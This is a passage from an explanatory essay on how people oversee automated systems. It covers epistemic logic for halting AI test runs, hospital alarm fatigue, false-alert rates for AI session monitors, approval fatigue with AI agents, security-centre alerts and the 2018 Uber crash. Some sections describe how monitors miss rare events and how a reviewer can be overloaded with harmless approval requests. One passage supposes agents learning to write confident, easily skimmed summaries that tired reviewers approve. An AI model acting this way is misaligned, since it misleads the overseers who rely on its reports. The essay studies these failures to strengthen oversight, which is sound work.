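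They regard this as a fault in the definition, and propose one based on what each person knows when a particular event happens to her, rather than what everyone knows at one instant. When the sender sends the message, she knows that the receiver will know, when he receives it, that she knew when she sent it, and so on. So a note sent by carrier pigeon can be common knowledge between the two cities, even though the flight takes between seven and eight hours, provided that pigeons always arrive. Speed doesn't matter much. The call is better than the email because the reviewer can be sure that his colleagues are getting the message, and he would lose that advantage if people often dropped off calls unnoticed.

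Halpern and Moses had earlier argued, more pragmatically, that people may safely act as if something were common knowledge as long as nobody will ever observe anything that conflicts with that assumption. For a short while after a message goes out (a fraction of a second on a call), some people have it and others do not, and anyone who acts in that interval can still make a mistake.

### What one person can do alone

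The generals need common knowledge because a general who attacks alone loses. Halting a test run doesn't require common knowledge if one person can do it and an unnecessary halt does little harm.

Suppose any member of the team may halt a run that has crossed its boundary. By Moses's principle that an agent must know the preconditions of its actions, the member who halts the run must first know that it has crossed. She does not have to know whether her colleagues know this, and they do not have to know what she is about to do, so one message is enough if it reaches someone who can halt the run. The reviewer who sends it may want a reply, so that he knows whether to try somebody else, but he does not need her to confirm that she received his confirmation. A default-to-pause rule, like the one OpenAI adopted after its July 2026 incident, does not require anyone to know that the run has crossed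 its boundary.

The members of the team do have to know the rule. Halpern and Moses take from Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall the idea that a group can get common knowledge in two ways. Its members can be present together when something happens, like the children in front of their father, or they can belong to a community, as licensed drivers all know what a red light means. A company can therefore use training to make its halting rule common knowledge months before an incident, so that only p has to be communicated during the incident.

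Restarting the run requires more knowledge than halting it. If the security lead sees no reason for the halt and switches the run back on, she undoes the decision-maker's work. A sensible rule might allow a restart only when all three know that somebody has fixed the cause. Whoever restarts the run must then know that everyone knows this. She can find out by emailing her two colleagues and waiting for both to reply. Two acknowledgements are therefore enough here, although no number of them would be enough for the generals.

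Some tasks do resemble the attack. For example, the security lead might have to cut the network at the same moment as the decision-maker stops the run, because doing either alone would destroy evidence. The obvious solution is to have one person do both.

### Private and suspected messages

Public announcement logic assumes that everyone hears every announcement, so it cannot represent the reviewer's private message to the security lead. Baltag and colleagues made this possible by modeling uncertainty about events in the same way as uncertainty about the situation. A person may be unable to tell what has just happened, just as she may be unable to tell which world is actual.

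An event model lists the events that may have taken place. Each event has a precondition, a statement that must be true for the event to happen. The model also specifies which events each person considers possible when a given event occurs. We update the team's knowledge by pairing each world with every event that could happen in it. A person considers a pair possible if she considered its world possible beforehand and considers its event possible now.

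Before the private message, there are two worlds, one in which the run crossed its boundary and one in which it did not. There are two events. Either the reviewer tells the security lead p, which requires p to be true, or nothing happens, which is always possible. That makes three pairs:

- The run crossed its boundary and the reviewer sent the message. This is what happened.
- The run crossed its boundary and nothing happened.
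- The run stayed inside its boundary and nothing happened.

The security lead has read the message, so she considers only the first pair possible and knows p. The decision-maker does not suspect that the two have been in touch, so she considers only the other two possible. In both of those, the security lead does not know p. The decision-maker therefore believes that the security lead does not know p either. This belief is false, and so is not knowledge, because the decision-maker has ruled out the actual situation.

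Now suppose the decision-maker sees her colleagues break off a conversation when she walks in, and they see that she has noticed. She cannot tell whether the reviewer passed on a message, so she considers all three pairs possible. She still does not know p, but she no longer believes anything false.

The difference shows when the security lead later says on a call, "I know whether the run crossed its boundary." That is true only in the first pair. The suspicious decision-maker deletes the other two and learns p, although nobody has told her. The unsuspecting decision-maker had already ruled out the first pair, so the remark leaves her with no possible situation. Baltag and colleagues encounter the same problem with a child who sleeps through an exchange between the other two children. They note that a real child would suspect cheating or a miscalculation, but they do not try to model that.

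The suspicious decision-maker succeeds partly because the model includes only one message that the reviewer could have sent. If the reviewer could also have told the security lead that the run stayed inside its boundary, her remark would reveal only that the two had talked. Whoever builds an event model has to think of every message that each person might suspect. This is hard even in a toy case, and Baltag and colleagues needed several attempts to model one openly suspected conversation between two children, which took five events.

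The example also shows how quickly secrecy complicates things. The model starts with seven possible worlds, and two of three children then tell each other that they do not know whether they are muddy. If they say it publicly, five worlds are left. If they say it while the third child sleeps, the model has 12. It has 14 if she openly suspects them, and 24 if she only pretends to be asleep and they do not realise it.

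### True, heard and believed

The solutions to these puzzles assume that every announcement is true and that everyone accepts it without question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls both assumptions unrealistic in many everyday situations, and incident calls are surely among them.

Suppose the reviewer misreads a log and sincerely announces that the run crossed its boundary, when in fact it stayed inside. Public announcement logic can't show what the team believes afterwards. In that logic, [A]B means that if A is true, B holds after A is announced, so when A is false the formula is true whatever B is. Yamada instead uses believed announcements, which delete no worlds but make everyone who hears them stop considering any world in which they are false. After the reviewer's mistake, the actual world is still in the model, but nobody on the call considers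 it possible. All three believe that the run crossed, believe that the others believe it, and so on, just as they would if it had.

A false announcement can become true when the listener accepts it. In Yamada's example, applied to the team, the decision-maker hears "the run crossed its boundary, or you believe that it did". Suppose that both halves are false. She knows that she does not believe the run crossed, so if she accepts the whole statement, she concludes that it did. She now believes that the run crossed, which makes the second half true, and with it the whole announcement.

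Even when everyone hears an announcement, they may not know that everyone heard it. If the decision-maker's connection sometimes drops and the reviewer cannot tell when, he does not know that she heard him, even if the line worked perfectly that day. The team is then in the same position as it was with the unanswered email. Asking each person to confirm aloud gives him one more level of knowledge, which is usually the one he needs. Lerouvillois and Straßburger mention research on asynchronous announcements, which drops the requirement that everyone receive the news at the same time.

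The most doubtful assumption is that listeners believe what they are told. The Anthropic reviewers who dismissed valid flags as false alarms had received the flags but did not believe them. In either kind of announcement logic, a listener cannot disbelieve an announcement. If she had already ruled out p and then accepts an announcement of it, she has no possible worlds left, and by the logician's definition she believes everything, including contradictions. A real decision-maker would more likely conclude that the reviewer had made a mistake.

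Probabilities describe her position better. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a run like this one crosses its boundary. The reviewer reports 90% of real crossings, but he also reports a crossing in 10% of the runs that stay inside. In 1,000 such runs, he correctly reports 90 of the 100 real crossings and falsely reports another 90. So when he announces p, there is a 50% chance that he is right. She still does not know p, but she could stop the run during the call under a rule that allowed some needless halts, as the driver's looser rule allowed some risk.

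## Alarm fatigue in hospitals and in the approval of AI agents' actions

The reviewer in the last example was right about half of the crossings he announced, and few alarm systems are right that often. When most alerts are false or trivial, people answer them slowly or not at all, a problem known as alarm fatigue. The most detailed measurements come from hospitals, where bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, blood pressure or oxygen level crosses a set limit.

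### Alarms at the bedside

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. There were about 2.6 million. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 187 per bed per day were audible. Four nurse scientists then compared 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms with the recorded signals and found that 88.8% were false. A patient brushing his teeth could set off a false alarm. Many true alarms also required no response. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% marked episodes too short to need treatment.

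The number of alarms varies widely between hospitals. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a 12-day count at the Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore that averaged 350 alerts per bed per day, and 771 in one unit.

Paine, Goel and colleagues, in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, collected 32 studies published up to April 2015. They call an alarm actionable if it warrants special attention or treatment, so a correct alarm about something unimportant does not count. The share of alarms that were actionable ranged from less than 1% to 26% in adult intensive care and from 20% to 36% on adult wards, and was 1% on the one children's ward. The studies were often weak, and in many of them a single person decided which alarms were actionable and nobody checked those decisions.

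For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues put cameras in the rooms of 40 patients at a children's hospital and timed how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. The median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. Nurses took longer when the same patient's monitor had produced more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. Bonafide and colleagues write that alarm fatigue could explain this, but with only 36 nurses they could not adjust for workload, and nurses whose patients set off many alarms may be slower because they are busier.

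Some patients have died after alarms that nobody answered. In 2010, a patient at an American medical centre went into cardiac arrest after several low-heart-rate alarms, and no one working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. According to Drew and colleagues, the federal agency that investigated concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration attributed 237 deaths between 2002 and 2004 to neglected alarms. Such counts do not show how many of the alarms people missed because of fatigue.

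### What happened when hospitals cut alarms

The simplest way to reduce alarms is to change the limit that triggers them. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman tested this in a randomised trial of 647 recovery-room patients (*Influence of pulse oximeter lower alarm limit on the incidence of hypoxaemia*). For about half the patients, the alarm sounded when blood oxygen fell below 90%, and for the others when it fell below 85%. Paine and colleagues report that the lower limit produced 61% fewer alarms but raised the incidence of low oxygen lasting more than a minute from 2% to 6%. Presumably, some of the alarms it removed would have brought nurses to the bedside in time.

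The researchers also calculated that keeping the limit at 90% and making the monitor wait 15 seconds before sounding would have removed about as many alarms, since many dips in oxygen are brief. But staff would have heard about sudden, severe drops later.

Staff can also adjust alarms for individual patients. In *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and colleagues paired eight units of a children's hospital and tossed a coin to choose one unit in each pair to try this. At a daily safety meeting, staff on the four chosen units discussed the patients whose monitors had sounded most often in the previous four hours. They might widen an alarm limit, replace a sensor, or stop monitoring a child who no longer needed it.

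Alarms for the children whom staff discussed fell by 97 a day more than those for other patients. None of these children had a cardiac or respiratory arrest that led to an emergency call, and none of the 26 calls to the hospital's rapid response team was related to the changes. Even with no related emergency in 580 discussions, the true rate of harm could be as high as about one in 200. Staff discussed fewer than one patient per unit per day, and alarms across the units barely changed, with 2 fewer per patient per day and a confidence interval from 7 fewer to 6 more.

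One hospital monitored the blood oxygen of every patient on a ward, but kept alarms rare by setting wide limits and a delay before each alarm. There were four alarms per patient per day, and emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges. Because the hospital also began monitoring patients it had not monitored before, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from keeping alarms rare.

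More recent research has not settled the matter. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine studies from 2021 to 2025. In one, adjusting alarm limits to individual patients cut non-actionable alarms by up to 43%, while another found more alarms overall after a similar change. The studies rarely measured patient outcomes. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it is uncertain whether the benefits last. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) found that new default settings and a standard training session did not reduce alarm fatigue in one unit.

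### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Better sensors would stop toothbrushing from setting off alarms, but the false alerts that come from looking for very rare events are harder to avoid.

Suppose a company's AI systems run a million sessions, and ten of them involve something serious. A monitor catches 90% of the serious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 9 serious sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones. Of 1,009 alerts, 9 are true, or about one in 112. In general, if p is the share of sessions that are serious, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is

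ph / (ph + (1 − p)f).

When p is tiny, the false alarms dominate because there are so many harmless sessions to produce them.

The company can move the monitor's threshold. The table shows the effect if suspicion scores follow the two bell curves described earlier. The second row is the monitor we started with.

| Serious sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
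|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 9.9 | 20,400 | 0.05% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 74% | 0.01% | 7.4 | 100 | 7% |
| 54% | 0.001% | 5.4 | 10 | 35% |

If each alert takes five minutes to check, the 1,009 alerts take 84 hours, about two weeks of one person's work. Lowering the threshold to catch almost every serious session increases this to 1,700 hours. Raising the threshold until a third of the alerts are true reduces the work to about an hour, but the monitor then misses nearly half of the serious sessions.

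This monitor is also unusually good, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 4.4. The hypothetical monitor in the first section had a d′ of 2, and would have to flag about 236,000 harmless sessions to catch nine of these ten harmful ones.

The company can get a better trade-off by having a second program review the 1,009 alerts. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true ones and wrongly keeps 5% of the false ones. About 58 alerts are left, of which 8 are true. The second program also discards about one true alert, so the two programs together miss almost two in ten harmful sessions. This calculation assumes that the programs make mistakes independently, but they may well flag the same harmless sessions.

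It also helps to monitor only the kinds of sessions where serious events are more common. If all ten serious sessions are among the 100,000 in which an agent has network access, monitoring only those gives 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones. But if the company is wrong about where serious events happen, it will miss any that occur in the other 900,000 sessions.

### Two reasons to ignore an alarm

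A nurse who doesn't respond to an alarm may be worn out from hearing hundreds a day, and so slower to notice any alarm or to get up when she does. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites research in which 75% to 79% of intensive care nurses had alarm-related stress and sleep disturbances.

Or she may have learned that alarms of this kind are usually false. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes disbelieving an alert as rational when most past alerts have been false, but catastrophic when the alert is true.

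Whether skipping an alert is rational depends on the harm a miss could do as well as the odds that the alert is true. If one alert in 112 is true, checking them all is worthwhile when the harm from missing a serious session is more than 112 times the burden of checking one alert. A serious AI incident surely outweighs a five-minute check by more than that, so the company should want every alert checked. But the reviewer spends the five minutes, while the harm from a miss falls mostly on others. Her experience may also mislead her, because if she opens 100 of these alerts, there is a 41% chance that every one is false, and she could easily conclude that the monitor never finds anything.

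If nurses respond slowly because they are worn out, they should be slower with every kind of alarm, get slower as a shift goes on, and speed up after rest. If they respond slowly because they distrust alarms, they should be slow only with the kinds that are usually false, and they should speed up after a recent true alarm but not after rest.

A later study of 38 nurses and 100 patients at the same children's hospital supports both. Nurses took a median of 10.4 minutes to respond to alarms. But HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that they responded to the 50 critical alarms, out of 11,745, in about a minute on average, so they had not stopped noticing alarms altogether. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, nurses responded faster if they had previously responded to an alarm that needed intervention, or if they had less than a year's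 experience. Both findings suggest that nurses learn which alarms to ignore. Nurses were also faster early in their shifts, which suggests that tiredness slowed them later.

Another study, on an adult ward, is harder to reconcile with the idea that nurses learn to distrust alarms. Nurses took 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds to those with the fewest, but Paine and colleagues note that response time was not associated with false alarms in particular. Over a third of the alarms on that ward needed action, so the nurses had less reason to distrust them.

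If reviewers are worn out, a company should give them breaks, rotate them between tasks, or hire more of them. These measures won't make reviewers trust a monitor that is wrong 99% of the time. If distrust is the problem, the company has to make alerts true more often, or at least show how likely each one is to be true, so that reviewers can tell an alert with a one-in-three chance of being real from one with a one-in-a-thousand chance. It can also tell reviewers what happened to the cases they escalated, since otherwise they may never learn that some were real. Removing false alerts helps with both exhaustion and distrust, although reviewers can also lose attention when they wait days for an alert.

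### Asking people to approve an agent's actions

AI agents that write and run software often stop before a risky step and ask a person for approval. Each request is an alert with a button to allow the action. A person who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, studied the guard, the software that decides which actions need approval. Turan wrote a test set of 125 actions and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Turan made the set difficult by including many actions, such as installing a software package, that could be harmless or harmful depending on the circumstances. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku scored the rest from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a threshold would run automatically, and the others would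 go to a person.

Turan assigned a penalty of 1 to a needless request, 5 to letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 to letting through one that should have been blocked. With these penalties, the best policy was to ask about almost everything. To catch every dangerous action, the guard had to ask about nearly all of the safe ones too. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet, could safely let a few through. Turan measured the guard's errors, but a user who minded interruptions more would choose different penalties and get a different policy.

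Turan also had a language model label the 125 actions three times, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-following reviewer. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. This shows that a model's answers depend heavily on its instructions about risk, but not how much human reviewers would disagree.

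The paper's best-known claim, that more oversight can make a system less safe, comes from a simulation. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until she reaches her capacity. After that, her chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 50, her chance is 80% at her sixtieth review and 20% from her ninetieth onwards. Turan then varied how many of the 125 actions the guard sent her.

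| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the guard sends the simulated reviewer fewer actions, it lets more dangerous ones through, but she is less tired when she reviews the dangerous ones that remain. If the guard sends her too few, her alertness no longer makes up for what it lets through. Anyone can also deliberately overload her with harmless requests, and asking her less often gives some protection against this.

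Turan says that this result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue and is not a finding about people. The assumption is strong, since the reviewer never recovers, even overnight. The result also depends on having only one reviewer. If three fresh reviewers, each with a capacity of 50, shared the 125 actions, each would review about 42 and none would get tired. Under the model's rules, they would catch every dangerous action. A company could therefore use the table to justify hiring two more reviewers as easily as to justify asking for fewer approvals.

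In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents not only tires reviewers but also weakens the skills that oversight needs, because people who let an agent do the work get less practice at it and lose track of what is going on. They take this idea from Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation in 1983. Their position paper contains no new measurements but cites studies by others, including one in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

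They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents to get more of them, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired reviewers approve. Reviewers would then scrutinise even less, and their approvals would be less useful as training data. Each step is plausible, but the paper does not show that the loop is happening.

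Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This explains why adapting might be harder, but only studies that follow reviewers over months could show whether they adapt. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better explanations would not solve the problem, because explanations can themselves be wrong and can increase misplaced trust, and because no interface makes up for hours of continuous approvals.

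Their remedies include:

- asking a person to record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation
- grouping related actions so that she can review them together
- leaving properties that need no judgement to automatic checks
- giving the job of approval to someone who does not benefit from the result
- having people regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that they keep the skill

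Pre-commitment and enforced breaks cost time, and the paper notes that users may prefer systems that do less to protect their judgement.

Neither paper measures how often real users approve requests, and a high approval rate would not by itself show that they had stopped reading. If 1% of requests deserve refusal, a perfectly attentive user approves 99% of them, and a user who clicks without reading approves 100%. Better evidence of inattention is that a user spends less and less time on each request while approving just as many, or spends no more time on complicated requests than on simple ones. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the user catches them. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

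### Security operations centres

Security operations centres, where analysts watch a company's networks for intruders, have long had the same problem with alerts, and their work is more like AI monitoring than nursing is. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Vectra AI, a security vendor, which found that these teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them, and consider 83% false.

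By those figures, about 760 alerts a day are genuine. If analysts chose which alerts to handle at random, they would leave about 510 of the genuine ones unhandled each day. But other research that the paper cites finds that analysts learn to ignore the kinds of alert that ordinary activity on their own network explains. This is the rational explanation again. Ignoring those alerts saves a lot of work, but it fails when an intruder's activity looks ordinary. The Vectra figures come from what teams reported, and the vendor sells products meant to reduce the problem, so they give only a rough idea of its size.

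Conklin and colleagues give the example of a sailor who watches a submarine's security display along with his other duties. An alert about a hostile connection can appear in the same list as one about outdated printer software. Some alerts concern faults that the crew cannot fix at sea, and others come from the way the system was installed and will never clear. The sailor is also busiest in some of the situations where an intrusion would do the most damage.

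They propose estimating how busy the operator is from data the vessel already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby ships. When he is busy, the system would hold back low-value alerts. When the vessel's outside connections make an attack more likely, it would lower the threshold for alerting him. They present it as a hypothesis that such data predict how well people review alerts, and they have not tested it.

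### Finding out what the filter missed

Every way of protecting reviewers from false alerts risks hiding a true one, as the recovery-room trial showed. The researchers could detect the harm because they measured oxygen levels in both groups, whether or not an alarm sounded. A company that raises a monitor's threshold usually has no such measurement, so it can't tell from a drop in alerts how much the monitor is missing.

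Conklin and colleagues would require their system to record everything it handled without the operator, and would require the operator to review a sample regularly. Reviewing a sample can reveal that a filter is discarding a whole class of real problems, but it is much less useful for finding rare events. In the example of a million sessions, the monitor misses one serious session, which is among about 999,000 that it did not flag. Someone who reads 1,000 of those at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

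Planted cases are more efficient, and they also show where findings get lost. Suppose a company plants 100 serious-looking sessions, the monitor flags 90 of them, and the reviewers escalate 60 of those 90. The monitor missed 10 and the reviewers did not escalate 30, so the company would gain more by helping its reviewers than by lowering the monitor's threshold, which would send them more false alerts. These figures apply to real incidents only to the extent that the planted sessions resemble them.

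## The 2018 Uber test-car crash: a hazard the system detected and the operator did not

Overseers can also miss a danger because the system they watch hardly ever needs them. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving software was controlling the car, a modified Volvo, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

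### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 350 feet ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects a "vehicle", not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes this to an unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and unknown object | Looking down |
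| 2.6 | Changes this to a bicycle, standing still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Predicts that the bicycle will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes this to an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes this to a bicycle in the car's path, which it can no longer steer round; a one-second delay begins | Looking down |
| 1 | Delay continues | Looks up |
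| 0.2 | Delay ends, and an alert sounds | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software predicted an object's movement from its type and previous positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the type changed. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it lost her earlier positions and so could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. But Uber trained its operators to expect this, and operators told investigators that they encountered such people.

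Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. When only hard braking could prevent a collision, the software waited so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. At 40 mph, an alert 0.2 seconds before impact sounds when the car is about 12 feet away.

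The delay was a bad design, but removing it would probably not have saved Herzberg. The operator looked up about a second before impact anyway. The software also limited how quickly braking could increase, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum braking allowed, and only 1.2 seconds were left before impact when the delay began. Far more time passed before the delay, because the software took 4.4 seconds after the first detection to recognise an emergency.

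An earlier alert might have worked. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. She might have reacted faster to an urgent warning, or more slowly to one she did not understand. Uber could have sounded an alert whenever the software kept changing its classification of something near the road, but it might have gone off many times on every trip, and she might have learned to ignore it.

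The Volvo had its own collision-warning and emergency-braking systems, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered these systems incompatible with Uber's, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one set of commands over the other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did nothing, the car would have missed her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British test centre got similar results with a real Volvo and a crash dummy.

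### An operator who was not watching

If the operator had been watching the road, the software's failure would probably not have mattered. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The longer figure is generous, because the car was still coming out of a bend when the radar detected her, and drivers in a bend seldom look beyond their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, with nothing blocking the view. In video from the car, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see much farther than the camera.

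The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. On her first loop of the route that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show she had not.

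The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software. It said Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to watch an automated system too little, usually because it seldom fails. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by the state of Arizona.

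A camera in each car filmed the operator, so Uber could have found out that its operators were not watching the road. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 the company identified 18 operators who had broken its phone ban, and it dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. None of her colleagues had reported her, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

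Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one ready to drive and the other recording unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator, with a tablet that made recording easier, so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do, including using the tablet, which meant looking away from the road. It also removed someone who might have noticed a hazard or reminded the driver to watch. A second person looking at a laptop might also have missed Herzberg, but the operator would have found it much harder to watch television beside a colleague.

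Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued in a separate statement that Uber's managers had become complacent too. In his view, they removed the second person because the tests were going so well.

### What experiments show about watching

Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, when radar operators on long patrols missed signals from submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps, one per second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which happened occasionally. They missed about 16% of these double jumps in the first half-hour and over a quarter in each of the next three half-hours.

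Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and they disagree about its cause. People may become less able to distinguish a signal from noise, or they may need stronger evidence before they report one. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, found evidence for both, and also for brief lapses in which people stop paying attention altogether.

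The vigilance decrement explains little about the Tempe crash, because Mackworth measured it in volunteers who were trying to see a tiny, brief movement, and Uber's operator was not looking for a person in the road. Experiments on complacency are more relevant because they examine how people divide their attention when a machine seems to be working well.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), which the NTSB cites, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do several tasks at once in a flight simulation. An automated system monitored the engine gauges, and participants had to catch any fault it missed. They caught about 33% of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when its reliability rose and fell during the session. In a further experiment, people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the faults the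 system missed.

This last result counts against the NTSB's statement that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. People can monitor it well for the length of an experiment if they have no other task. When they have several tasks, they attend less to whatever looks steady, which is often a sensible way to divide limited attention. In the Uber crash, the operator had introduced the competing task herself.

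Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without question, or to assume that nothing is wrong when the system gives no alert. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested both forms in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students flew a simulated aircraft, some of them with an automated aid that issued a prompt when an event needed a response. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the instruments. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

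The effect may be smaller among professionals, who have more at stake than students in a laboratory. In *Automation Bias* (2012), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed studies from several fields and pooled results from medicine, where wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Since good advice also prevents errors, a doctor who relies too much on a reliable computer may still make fewer mistakes than a doctor without one.

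### Why better automation can be harder to watch

The NTSB also cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. One reason is that rare failures give people little experience of why they need to keep watching. Uber's operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode since her training. Suppose a poor system needs an operator to intervene on one loop in ten. Over 73 loops, she will almost certainly have to intervene several times, and will learn to keep watching. If a better system needs her to intervene on only one loop in 1,000, there is a 93% chance that she will never have to do so in 73 loops, and she could watch television on every loop without any bad result.

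An operator's inattention can cancel out improvements in the system. Suppose that over 10,000 loops a poor system fails 1,000 times and its alert operator catches 99% of the failures, leaving 10 uncaught. A better system fails only 10 times, but if its operator has stopped watching, she misses all 10. A system that failed fewer than 10 times would leave fewer uncaught failures even if nobody watched. The most dangerous period may therefore be when the system is good enough that its operator stops paying attention but not good enough to run without her.

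### Would a more careful operator have been enough?

The NTSB was right that a more careful operator would probably have prevented this crash. But Uber had already tried to get careful operators. It checked their driving records, trained them for three weeks, banned phone use, and told them to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. It could not tell from how trips ended who was following these rules, because careful and careless operators both brought the car back undamaged on nearly every trip.

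Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. Uber's operator could prevent harm as long as she watched the road herself. But if she relied on the system to alert her, as she had done successfully earlier in the trip, she had only a fifth of a second to react.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system made carelessness easier to detect by sounding a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sending a report to a supervisor. Uber also made carelessness less dangerous. It left Volvo's emergency braking switched on, removed the one-second delay, and let its own software brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It also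 cut the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. According to Uber's own simulation, its newer software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg without the operator's help.

### How people supervise driverless cars now

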